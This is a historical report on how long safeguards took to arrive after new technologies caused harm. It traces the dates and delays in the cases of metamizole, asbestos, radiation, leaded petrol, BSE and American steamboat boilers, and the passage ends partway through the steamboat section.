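# How long safety countermeasures took to arrive after new technologies caused harm

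## How the delay between harm and safeguard is measured

The response lag is the time from the first serious harm from a new technology to a countermeasure that works. It has ranged from days to more than a century. Historians, epidemiologists and regulators have all tried to measure it, but their figures often disagree, even about a single case, because they choose different events as the start and end points.

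The length of the lag matters because much policy relies on reactive learning, which means letting a technology spread, watching for harm and correcting it afterwards. This works only if the correction comes before the damage is permanent, so anyone who relies on it is guessing how long correction will take and how long the damage can still be undone. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a volume of case histories covering 1896 to 2000, compared the dates when somebody first identified a hazard with the dates of effective action. In many of the cases the gap was years or decades, and in some it was over a century. The editors thought that many decision makers had simply assumed that major problems would "emerge in good time for corrective action". That assumption is now disputed for advanced artificial intelligence, which is partly why researchers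 outside the history of regulation have started to collect these cases.

### Seven dates and three delays

A complete case has seven dates. Introduction is when people begin to use the technology in ordinary life. First serious harm is the first documented death, grave injury or large loss that the technology causes, even if nobody understands the cause at the time. The early warning is the first credible evidence or argument that the technology does or will do serious harm. Acceptance of the cause comes next, when the people with power to act mostly stop disputing it. The first rule, the effective countermeasure and worldwide adoption follow. A countermeasure can be a law, a design change, a withdrawal or a working practice, and it counts as effective only if the harm measurably falls afterwards.

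Observed harm, agreement on its cause, and a safeguard do not always come in that order. Chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, eleven years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. Regulators also sometimes act while scientists are still arguing about the cause.

Three delays make up the response lag. The time to notice runs from first serious harm to accepted cause, the time to decide from accepted cause to first rule, and the time to take effect from first rule to effective countermeasure. With H for the year of first harm, C for accepted cause, R for first rule and E for effective countermeasure:

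E − H = (C − H) + (R − C) + (E − R)

Separating the time taken to notice a harm from the time taken to decide on a response is useful because each has its own remedy. Better monitoring shortens the time to notice but does not speed up a government that already knows and is stalling. The boundary between noticing and deciding can be unclear. The European Environment Agency distinguishes societal ignorance, where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from institutional ignorance, where somebody has it but the decision makers do not. If a factory doctor understands a disease for twenty years before the ministry hears of it, those years could count as either noticing or deciding. This report counts them as time to notice, which ends when the ministry learns of the disease.

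### A worked example: metamizole

Metamizole, also called dipyrone, is a painkiller and fever medicine that the German company Hoechst launched in 1922. In rare patients it causes agranulocytosis, a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, which can make infections fatal. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) use the drug in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* to show how unevenly countries respond. They date the first recorded death to 1952 and the first withdrawals, in Norway and Sweden, to 1974. Sweden allowed the drug back on the market in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while it stayed on sale elsewhere.

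From first recorded death to first withdrawal, then, took 22 years. But most of these dates are softer than they look.

The first recorded death attributed to metamizole is dated 1952, but there was a warning of some kind before then. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024) traces the association between metamizole and agranulocytosis back to the 1940s. It is also a little doubtful that metamizole caused the death. Chetley (1993), in *Dipyrone*, a history written for a network of groups campaigning against the drug, lists under 1952 a review in the *British Medical Journal* by G. Discombe, with eleven cases and eight deaths among 1,272 patients in four earlier series. The title of Discombe's paper names amidopyrine, an older and chemically related drug. If the 1952 date comes from that paper, which is plausible but not certain, the delay is measured from deaths caused by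 metamizole's parent compound. First recorded deaths are also dated by when they were reported. Onakpoya and colleagues had no information on how long any death went unreported, though they thought such gaps were short.

The withdrawal date also varies between sources. The same team's 2016 table, *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions*, dates the first withdrawal to 1965, probably based on Australia's withdrawal of the drug in the mid-1960s. That shortens the delay from 22 years to 13. Prescrire International's *Sagas* (2025) puts the first Swedish withdrawal in 1975, a year later than Onakpoya and colleagues do. The difference hardly matters for one drug, but it gives an idea of the error in any such date.

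Metamizole's harm took a long time to notice because agranulocytosis is rare and other drugs also cause it, so a single doctor sees too few cases to be sure of the cause. According to Chetley, Hoechst asked epidemiologists at Boston University to investigate in 1978, and their first report came out in 1986. *Metamizole-induced agranulocytosis (MIA)* (Tomidis Chatzimanouil, Goppelt and colleagues, 2023) describes their study as the first systematic investigation. It compared 221 patients with 1,425 hospital controls and found up to a 24-fold higher risk among metamizole users in Berlin, Ulm and Barcelona, but no increase in Israel and Budapest.

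Estimates of the absolute risk differed even more. The Boston group estimated about one case per 1.1 million weeks of use. In Sweden, *Agranulocytosis and other blood dyscrasias associated with dipyrone (metamizole)* (Hedenmalm and Spigset, 2002) estimated one case per 1,439 prescriptions. *Utilization pattern of metamizole in northern Sweden and risk estimates of agranulocytosis* (Bäckström and colleagues, 2002) estimated one in 1,400 for outpatients and one in 31,000 for hospital patients, and noted that many outpatients took the drug for longer than recommended. Part of the spread comes from comparing weeks of use with prescriptions, which are different units. The remaining difference is still large enough that one government could ban the drug and a neighbouring one could allow its sale, each citing a respectable study.

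Sweden illustrates the three-part split. A Swedish estimate of one case per 3,000 users appeared in 1973, and the withdrawal followed in 1974. If the cause was accepted in 1973 and a withdrawal works almost at once, the lag is 21 years to notice, one to decide and none to take effect. If the cause was not settled until the 1986 study, the lag is 34 years to notice and minus 12 to decide. The total is 22 years either way, and the negative number means that Swedish regulators acted before the argument was over. Neither version can account for the reversal of the withdrawal in 1995, because the sequence assumes that each date occurs only once.

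Germany is harder to score. Its health authorities restricted metamizole in 1982 and again in 1986, and from January 1987 patients needed a prescription. Chetley reports that sales of Hoechst's main brand there nearly halved that year. Lower sales are at best indirect evidence of less harm, and the drop did not last. Hille, Hug and colleagues (2026) report in *Metamizole-induced agranulocytosis from a German intensive care perspective* that German prescriptions rose from 25 million daily doses in 1997 to 288 million in 2023. Cascorbi and Baron (2026) observe in *Metamizole* that many German hospitals now regard the drug as almost indispensable after surgery. This is a small instance of the control dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it.

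In Finland, it is hard to tell whether harm "measurably fell" after the safeguards were introduced. Between 2011 and 2015, the Finnish register received 20 reports of agranulocytosis or serious neutropenia, a milder shortage of the same cells. Two of those patients died. In 2017 the regulator introduced smaller packs, a patient alert card and a letter to doctors, and 12 more reports followed. In 2021 it added boxed warnings, and 7 more followed, one of them fatal. The regulator concluded that the measures had failed, the manufacturer moved to take its product off the market, and in June 2024 Finland asked for a review of the drug across Europe. However, the yearly average had fallen from four reports to about three, then to a little over two. With counts this small and no sales figures, the decline could reflect a modest success or chance.

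The European review left metamizole on the market. *Measures to minimise serious outcomes of known side effect with painkiller metamizole* (European Medicines Agency, 2024) set out new wording for the product information, meant to help patients and doctors catch the side effect early. Eighteen European states authorised the drug at the time, and three of them allowed its sale without a prescription.

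| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 1922 | First recorded death, 1952 | 30 |
| Launch, 1922 | Withdrawal in Norway and Sweden, 1974 | 52 |
| First recorded death, 1952 | First withdrawal in the 2016 table, 1965 | 13 |
| First recorded death, 1952 | Withdrawal in Norway and Sweden, 1974 | 22 |
| First recorded death, 1952 | Prescription rule in Germany, 1987 | 35 |
| First recorded death, 1952 | Second withdrawal in Sweden, 1999 | 47 |
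| First recorded death, 1952 | Withdrawal everywhere | 74 by 2026, and still running |

Each of these answers is correct for some question. Counting only withdrawals, as Onakpoya and colleagues do, leaves out the German prescription rule and every label change. The last row also wrongly treats continued sale as a sign that a safeguard has yet to arrive. Regulators in eighteen countries would say that they know about the deaths and judge the benefit to be larger. Dates alone cannot show whether a response is late or officials have decided to accept the risk.

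### Permanent for whom

Irreversible harm is damage that no later action can undo on a human timescale. Whether a case qualifies depends on whether the damage is assessed for a person, a population or the whole world.

Harm to an individual can become permanent early. Hille and colleagues describe seven patients who needed intensive care in Freiburg between 2022 and 2025 because of metamizole. One, a 24-year-old man who had taken it after a wisdom tooth was removed, went home after 25 days. Two of the seven died, and a third lost toes. Across Europe, the European Medicines Agency counted 1,200 reports of agranulocytosis and related conditions between January 2014 and May 2024, of which 120 ended in death. A response lag measured from a death already includes permanent harm to an individual, however quickly the safeguard follows.

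Most cases of harm from metamizole appear within weeks of the first dose, so a country that stops using the drug soon stops having new cases, and nothing lingers in the water or soil. Other technologies have longer-lasting effects. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, stay in the environment for many years after production ends. The hormone diethylstilboestrol harmed the children of the women who took it. Fish stocks that crash can take a long time to recover, if they recover at all. In cases like these, a rule may work as intended while people go on suffering from what happened before it.

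When damage is global, there is no unaffected place to compare with or retreat to. The European Environment Agency notes that with global hazards there is only one "experimental" model. Governments weighing metamizole, by contrast, could watch other countries, some with the drug and some without it, and learn from the deaths there.

How far a harm reaches and how long it lasts are separate questions. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, grades past disasters as local, regional or global and by how deadly or destructive they were. It rates Chernobyl as catastrophic locally and significant regionally, and the Covid-19 pandemic as significant globally. The pandemic killed millions of people, a permanent loss for them and their families, but the institutions that had to respond survived. Claims that societies always recover from their technological mistakes and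 claims that safeguards always come too late are often about harm at different levels.

### Base rates and remembered cases

A base rate is how often something happened, or how long it typically took, in a set of past cases called the reference class. Forecasters use base rates to predict new cases, and their choice of reference class can determine the prediction. For example, the drug metamizole belongs to the classes of withdrawn drugs, drugs with a rare fatal reaction, and popular products with a known danger. These classes may have different typical delays, and there is no rule for deciding which one a new technology belongs to.

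Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A case history can show what caused a delay and who was blocking whom, but not how common such delays are. Samples of many drugs or pollutants give a typical delay, but a list of withdrawals omits every product that has yet to be withdrawn, a gap that statisticians call censoring. Judging whether a countermeasure worked requires counts of the harm from before and after. Onakpoya and colleagues mention that asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after the asthma drug fenoterol left the market, although in any such comparison something else may have changed in the same years. Cases in which people caught a hazard in time show that this is possible, but give little indication of how often to expect it.

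The measured delay also depends on which cases are recorded. Cases become famous largely because they went badly, and a volume about late lessons has little reason to include a hazard that a factory engineer noticed and fixed within a week. A base rate drawn from such a volume will make the usual delay look longer than it was. The AI Impacts list leans the other way, because it collects events that activists used to win new policies and dates each one from when the public heard about it. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, became public in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. The list's dating gives a lag of two years, although the men in the study had been harmed for decades before the law passed. Both collections omit harms that nobody has yet traced to their cause, for which the delay is still growing.

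## Case histories of slow-building harms

The European Environment Agency's finding of decades-long gaps rests on fourteen case histories. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), Harremoës, Gee and colleagues asked specialists to write these histories and answer the same four questions in each: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what the resulting costs and benefits were, and what later decision makers could learn. The question about costs and benefits was the hardest, and few specialists could answer it fully. A second volume (European Environment Agency, 2013) added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning in Japan and several hazards that scientists were still debating.

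With asbestos, X-rays, leaded petrol and BSE (the cattle disease that spread to people), the first warning came close to the first injury, whereas with ozone depletion it came well before. The four cases otherwise differ enough that an explanation for the delay in one often fails for another.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that insulates well and does not burn. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years factories were making more than a hundred products from it. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, named asbestos work among four dusty trades that were injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had looked at the dust under a microscope and found it sharp and jagged, like glass.

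A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people who worked in the carding room when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial disease in 1906, and added that factories were said to be taking more care over dust by then. Nobody checked the account of the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list. That same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who spun and wove asbestos, but his report also got little attention.

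The first asbestos rule came 33 years after Deane's report, largely because nobody had counted the sick workers. British factory officials reviewed the danger in 1912 and 1917 and thought the evidence too thin. Insurers in the United States and Canada needed less evidence, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The first proper health study, published in 1930, covered 363 workers. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66% of those with twenty years or more in the job. These figures were probably too low, since the investigators examined only people still well enough to work. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust controls in 1931.

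The controls did very little for almost forty years. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the people who fitted and removed insulation, who often breathed more dust. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

Meanwhile, researchers were finding that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1953 the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers in Rochdale. He found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer among those with at least twenty years of exposure, and published his results in 1955 although the directors tried to stop him. The British government took about thirty more years to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer, partly because smoking made the cause harder to establish. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.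 All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste heaps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, and it took about 40 years to appear.

Most experts accepted the link between asbestos and cancer by 1964, but Britain's new dust limit of 1969 took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later estimated that one in ten workers would get asbestosis at the permitted level. World asbestos production grew until 1975, when it reached five million tons, according to *The Asbestos War*. France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999.

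The asbestos ban came decades too late for many people. Slavin (2006), in *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous*, gives an estimate of about 90,000 mesothelioma deaths in Britain between 1968 and 2050, 65,000 of them after 2001. On those figures, more than 70% of the deaths come after the ban. Harremoës and colleagues describe such cases as decades-long "pipelines" of harm that no later action can shut off. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimates that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had some 34,000 fewer victims, out of 52,600 expected by 2030.

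### X-rays and radium

Radiation injuries were obvious almost at once. Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays in 1895, and Lambert, in *Radiation*, records reports of damaged eyes and skin from 1896. Thomas Edison was among those who gave warnings. His assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm to radiation burns and died in 1904. Between 1900 and 1904 William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers on how to use the rays more safely. His test for whether a tube had enough shielding was to leave a photographic plate outside it for seven minutes and see whether the plate fogged. He also warned against X-raying pregnant women.

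Most doctors ignored Rollins. X-rays were enormously useful to them, and some blamed the injuries on static electricity or unusually sensitive patients. Radiologists also had no agreed unit of exposure until 1928, which made it hard to specify a limit. The German Radiological Society published voluntary rules in 1913, but the much better X-ray tube that William Coolidge invented that year probably did more to reduce doses.

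Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898. During and after the First World War, young women in New Jersey and elsewhere painted watch and instrument dials with luminous radium paint, shaping their brushes with their lips because it was faster. The first bone cancer among them dates from 1923. A New York dentist described the painters' diseased jaws in 1924 but blamed phosphorus. In 1925 Harrison Martland, a local pathologist, began a study that identified radium as the cause. Researchers later found 55 bone cancers among nearly 3,000 of these women. Other Americans drank radium on purpose, buying 400,000 bottles of one radium tonic between 1925 and 1930.

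Early radiation limits aimed to prevent burns because burns were the harm everyone could see. A 1925 proposal would have allowed about 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the present limit for workers. By 1934 two British authors had collected reports of more than 200 radiologists who had died of cancers that colleagues attributed to radiation. But it took until 1949 for an international meeting to conclude that any dose might carry some risk. Britain passed its first legal controls in 1961 and did not regulate patients' doses until 1988.

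Doctors were also slow to accept Rollins's warning about pregnancy. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart reported that children whose mothers had been X-rayed while pregnant were more likely to get leukaemia. Other doctors did not generally believe her until the 1970s. A later estimate attributed about 75 childhood cancers a year in Britain to these X-rays. If that rate held for the twelve years or more before doctors accepted her finding, at least 900 children became ill or died because of the delay.

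### Lead in petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops an engine from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist at General Motors, discovered this use for it in the early 1920s. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace the first warning to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about this, Midgley answered that the company had considered the matter very seriously, though without experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

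In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, after hallucinations and violent paranoia, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more had died at two other sites. New York banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that lead poisoning would build up so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, thought that 27 months of sales would already have produced some poisonings if the fuel were dangerous. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive.

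Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive for gasoline while a committee of scientists spent seven months examining 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but said that longer exposure might produce a different result and asked for government research to continue. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive.

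Robert Kehoe, who ran the industry's laboratory, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was normal and therefore harmless. When critics objected that both groups breathed the same air, he tested people in a remote farming village in Mexico and found lead there too. Clair Patterson, a geochemist with no background in public health, exposed the flaw in 1965. He had kept finding lead contamination in his samples while measuring the age of the Earth. He used evidence from ice cores, mummies and deep-sea fish to work out that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, and that Kehoe's Mexican farmers had been contaminated like everyone else.

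The deadlock over leaded gasoline finally ended partly because lead happens to ruin the platinum in catalytic converters, which General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit to its cars to meet new air-quality law. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, officials at the Environmental Protection Agency worried that somebody might invent a converter without platinum, so in 1973 they also issued a rule that cut lead on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued, won at first, and lost on appeal in 1976.

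Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. This is the clearest evidence in any case here that a countermeasure worked, because researchers measured the lead in people's bodies as its use in petrol declined. *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of leaded petrol sales in the United States to 1986 and a European ban to 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey. Most of the brain damage in children who grew up before the phase-out is permanent.

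### BSE

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British herds because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other animals. The Ministry of Agriculture acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. The ministry was responsible for both helping farmers sell food and making sure the food was safe. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000* that the conflict between these duties explains much of what followed.

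British officials realised from the start that people might catch BSE. They told the ministry's scientists to keep quiet about the disease, and the government's Chief Medical Officer did not hear of it until March 1988. By the middle of that year there had been about 1,200 recorded cases in cattle, and most of these visibly sick animals went for human food. Destroying them would have cost about £1.5 million in compensation. Officials had proposed a slaughter policy in February 1988, but the minister refused because he could not see where the money would come from and thought the policy would hurt exports.

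At its first meeting, in June 1988, a new expert committee told the ministry to keep sick cattle out of food. The ministry also announced a ban on feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to cattle and sheep. Pigs and poultry could still have the old feed, which kept getting mixed into cattle feed for about six years. A ban on brains and certain other organs in human food followed in November 1989. Between the committee's advice and this ban, by one estimate, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway to showing symptoms.

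Ministers based their reassurances on the theory that BSE was a form of scrapie, a disease of sheep. Nobody had evidence that eating meat from sheep with scrapie made people ill, although the US Department of Agriculture had decided in the mid-1970s to keep such animals out of food, partly out of concern about a possible link to a human brain disease. Scientists could have tested the ministers' theory by feeding scrapie-infected material to cattle, but that experiment did not begin until 1996. Research that started in 1989 eventually found that cows pass BSE to their calves. In June 1990 the agriculture minister told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe", a few weeks after the government's advisers had said that nobody could rule out a risk.

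The reassurance became a reason for not doing more. Environmental health officers suggested that slaughterhouses remove the meat from a cow's head before splitting the skull, to keep brain tissue off it. This was cheap and sensible, but officials rejected it because it might make people ask about spinal cords. Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2007), in *Mad Cow Disease*, argue more generally that the early response limited what the government could do later. The reassurance also affected the people who enforced the rules. A representative of the enforcement staff said they had suspected that the ban on brains and organs was "a bit of window dressing", and unannounced inspections in 1995 found 48% of slaughterhouses breaking it.

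The policy collapsed in March 1996, when the government's advisers concluded that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in unusually young patients. Cleeland (2018), in *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, counts 170,000 infected cattle, 4.4 million killed as a precaution and 164 human deaths in Britain. In 1999 one leading researcher thought the eventual number of human cases could be anywhere from about a hundred more to a million. Britain's total ended up near the bottom of that range, partly because of the controls of 1988 and 1989, though luck probably played a large part.

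| | Asbestos (Britain) | X-rays | Leaded petrol (US) | BSE (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | 1898 | 1896 | 1924 | 1986 in cattle, 1995 in people |
| First credible warning | 1898 | 1896 | 1922 | 1986 |
| Cause accepted | 1930 for asbestosis, 1964 for mesothelioma | 1949 for cancer at low doses | 1977 | 1996 for people |
| First rule | 1931 | 1913 (voluntary, Germany), 1961 (law, Britain) | 1973 (federal) | 1988 |
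| Harm measurably fell | Deaths still rising in the 1990s | No reliable count | 1976–80 | After 1992, in cattle |
| End of use | 1999 | Still in use | 1986, worldwide 2021 | Not applicable |

Harremoës and colleagues thought that a lack of political will had mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. The lack of information was itself partly due to a lack of will, since the US Public Health Service could have done the research on leaded petrol that its own committee asked for in 1926. Taken alone, the dates would suggest that information mattered more. For both leaded petrol and low-dose radiation, the cause was accepted 53 years after the first harm, and the United States regulated lead four years before its government formally accepted the evidence.

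### What held the responses back

Latency, the time between exposure and disease, was the main reason for the delay in acting on asbestos. By the time researchers had followed workers for long enough to find cancers, the factory had usually improved its ventilation, so the company could blame the deaths on past conditions. Murray had said something similar in 1906. At a conference in 1964, a study of the Rochdale factory supported the view that the danger might have gone completely. Finding out whether the improved conditions are safe takes another 20 to 40 years, and by then the factory has changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". It also applies to radiation cancers, but hardly to lead, because lead levels in the blood rose and fell quickly. Lead's harm escaped notice because the effect on each child was small. Needleman and Gee describe an average loss of five IQ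 points, which no doctor could detect in a single child but which would roughly double the number of people with severe disabilities across a population.

Better monitoring would have helped in three of the four cases. Deane pointed out in 1898 that only reliable death statistics could prove the danger in a trade like asbestos. For BSE, the ministry could have afforded a survey of apparently healthy cattle in slaughterhouses from the beginning, but did not carry one out until 1999. X-rays are the exception, because people had counted the dead radiologists by 1934 and legal protection still took another 27 years to arrive in Britain.

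Scientists get funding and publications more easily for problems that others already recognise, so an unfamiliar hazard can go unstudied for a long time even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean searched 78 environmental and toxicology journals for the years 2000 to 2009. Lead came up in nearly 9,000 articles. Thirteen widely used chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency had listed as badly in need of study came up 352 times in total, and five of them never appeared.

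In all four cases people took an absence of evidence for evidence of safety. Hayhurst did this with his 27 months of petrol sales, and the agriculture minister did it with beef. The scientists who set the first limit for radium in the body chose an amount that had produced no visible effect and assumed that anything below it was harmless. Asbestos workers pointed to the healthy old men at the company's Christmas party for pensioners, overlooking those who had died. Statistics can mislead in the same way. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff followed insulation workers, their extra lung cancers became statistically clear only after 25 years, so a ten-year study of the same men would have found "no significant effect". Grandjean points out that readers often take such a result to mean there is no hazard, when the study may only have been too small or too short.

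Leaded petrol is the best example of manufactured doubt, in which a company protects its product by confusing or suppressing the evidence. General Motors paid for government animal tests on condition that Ethyl could review the reports before publication, and Ethyl wanted the word "lead" kept out of them. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute stopped funding him. Midgley had driven a car on a blend of petrol and alcohol in 1921 and praised the blend to other engineers, yet by 1925 he and his superior were saying that scientists knew of no alternative to lead.

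The asbestos companies did some of the same things, but not everyone thinks malice is the main explanation. In a review of a history of Turner Brothers' parent company, Kay criticises the company's secrecy but argues that the asbestos tragedy was a cruel trick of nature and not fundamentally anyone's fault. That seems fair for mesothelioma, which nobody could have predicted in 1931. It is less convincing for asbestosis, because the government knew about the disease and had a law to prevent it for decades, but inspectors hardly ever prosecuted.

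The explanation is different for BSE, where the false confidence came from a ministry and may have been sincere. EMFs.info quotes the official inquiry under Lord Phillips, which found that most of those handling BSE believed it posed no risk to humans but did not trust the public to stay as calm as they were. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone doubt that the evidence supports the inquiry's kinder conclusions. Sincere or not, the false confidence had much the same effect on slaughterhouses. With X-rays, doctors liked their machines, and there is little sign that anyone manufactured doubt, at least before the nuclear industry existed.

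The last common explanation is that safeguards come late when the harm falls on people without power. Turner Brothers was paying asbestos widows £1 a week, an amount that had barely changed since the 1930s, while its annual profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965. Because the price of asbestos left out the cost of the disease it caused, safer substitutes looked expensive. Children could not lobby against leaded petrol. Britain kept selling its suspect cattle feed abroad after banning it at home, and exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community doubled between 1988 and 1989.

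An imbalance of power does not easily explain why radiologists were as slow as anyone to adopt safety measures. They were well-educated professionals who controlled their own equipment, and they were dying from their own work. Beef farmers and taxpayers also suffered from the delay over BSE, which the government expected to cost £4.2 billion between 1996 and 2001. The ministry had been protecting the industry's sales for the next year or two, at the industry's own expense a few years later. Short-term thinking seems to explain these delays better.

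### Twelve lessons from fourteen failures

The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from the 2001 cases, most of them about gathering more knowledge. Governments should allow for complete surprises as well as known risks, keep up long-term monitoring, look for blind spots, bring different scientific fields together, and check how people use a technology in practice. They should question its claimed benefits, compare it with alternatives, listen to workers and local people, and consider the values of different groups. Regulators should be independent of the industries they regulate, and institutions should remove their own obstacles to learning. The twelfth lesson is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern.

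That last lesson conflicts with several of the others, and the editors knew it. In the North American Great Lakes, involving more scientific disciplines made it less clear which pollutant was killing the birds. A British committee on antibiotics in farming had decided by 1969 that it knew enough to act, and said that calls for more research should not cause delay. With asbestos and BSE, however, a little well-aimed research at the start would have saved years. A minister cannot tell from the lessons which of these situations the country is in.

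The cases also cannot show how often warnings go unheeded, because the European Environment Agency chose them from well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood fairly well. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the Agency also looked for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but found none strong enough to include. It did study false alarms for the 2013 volume, but most of the cases in both volumes are still ones where people ignored a correct warning. A critic writing for the Cambridge Network called the Agency "an organisation with a mission". That may be so, but most of the dates in these histories come from official inquiries, court records and medical journals, and they would look bad whoever reported them.

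An author who starts from 400,000 expected cancer deaths and searches the archives will probably find somebody who warned of the danger. Deane's report of 1898 looks prophetic because asbestos turned out to be so deadly. At the time it was a few paragraphs in a long annual report, about one of four dusty trades, and an official reading it had many other complaints to consider. The case histories do not include those other complaints, so readers cannot tell how many were also right, or judge how badly the official did.

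## Sudden disasters, the rules that followed and whether they worked

People notice a boiler explosion almost at once, unlike most of the damage from asbestos and leaded petrol, so any long delay must come from finding the cause, choosing a rule or making the rule work. On American steamboats, all three took years. The first deadly explosion was in 1816 and the first law that clearly reduced explosions came in 1852, a response lag of 36 years.

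### Steamboat boilers before 1852

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. On 9 June 1816 a boiler on the *Washington* burst near Marietta, Ohio, and scalding water killed several of the crew. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) and 45 elsewhere in the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The historian Louis Hunter put the national death toll between 1816 and 1848 at about 3,270. The economist David Denault later rechecked the records and found 2,221 deaths in roughly the same period. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, prefers Denault's figure to the older ones.

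Western boats were dangerous partly because their boilers could easily run low on water. A typical boiler had only an inch of water above its flues, the pipes that carry hot gas through it, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The engine drove the pump that topped up the water, so the pump stopped whenever the boat stopped at a landing, while the fires kept burning. If the water fell too low, the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Many of the engineers had only a few months' training. However, they had a sensible reason for running at high pressure, because a boat that lacked power in a fast current could hit the bank or another boat. Bernhardt notes that more passengers drowned in such accidents than died in explosions.

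In 1817, within a year of the first explosion, a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended some of the right safeguards: two safety valves on every boiler, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and pressure tests like those for gun barrels. The state legislature ignored the panel. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but their laws applied only to travel within each state.

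France adopted similar safeguards much faster. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes how French officials read about explosions in England and the United States and in 1823 required a valve out of the workers' reach, along with metal plates that would melt if the boiler got too hot. France had not yet had a boiler accident of its own. By 1828 it had a formula for the minimum thickness of a boiler wall:

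t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness, d the boiler's diameter and n its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. The French government could do this partly because France had only about two hundred steam engines. Britain had thousands, and changing them all would have been expensive. Parliament rejected a steamboat bill in 1817, regulated steamboat boilers in 1852 and did not regulate factory boilers until 1902.

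American legislators also had difficulty because engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then blew up. Others thought that cold water hitting red-hot iron flashed into steam. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a society of mechanics and scientists in Philadelphia, was already looking into explosions. He gave it about $1,500 for experiments, the first time the federal government had paid for private research.

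The Institute's researchers built a small glass boiler to watch what happened inside, and an iron one for larger tests. They found no sign that water turned into explosive gas. Adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. In a quarry outside the city, they slowly raised the pressure in test boilers until they burst, which showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden surge of steam. Their reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Congress did not act on them at first. Few steamboat engineers saw the findings, because the Institute printed only 500 separate copies.

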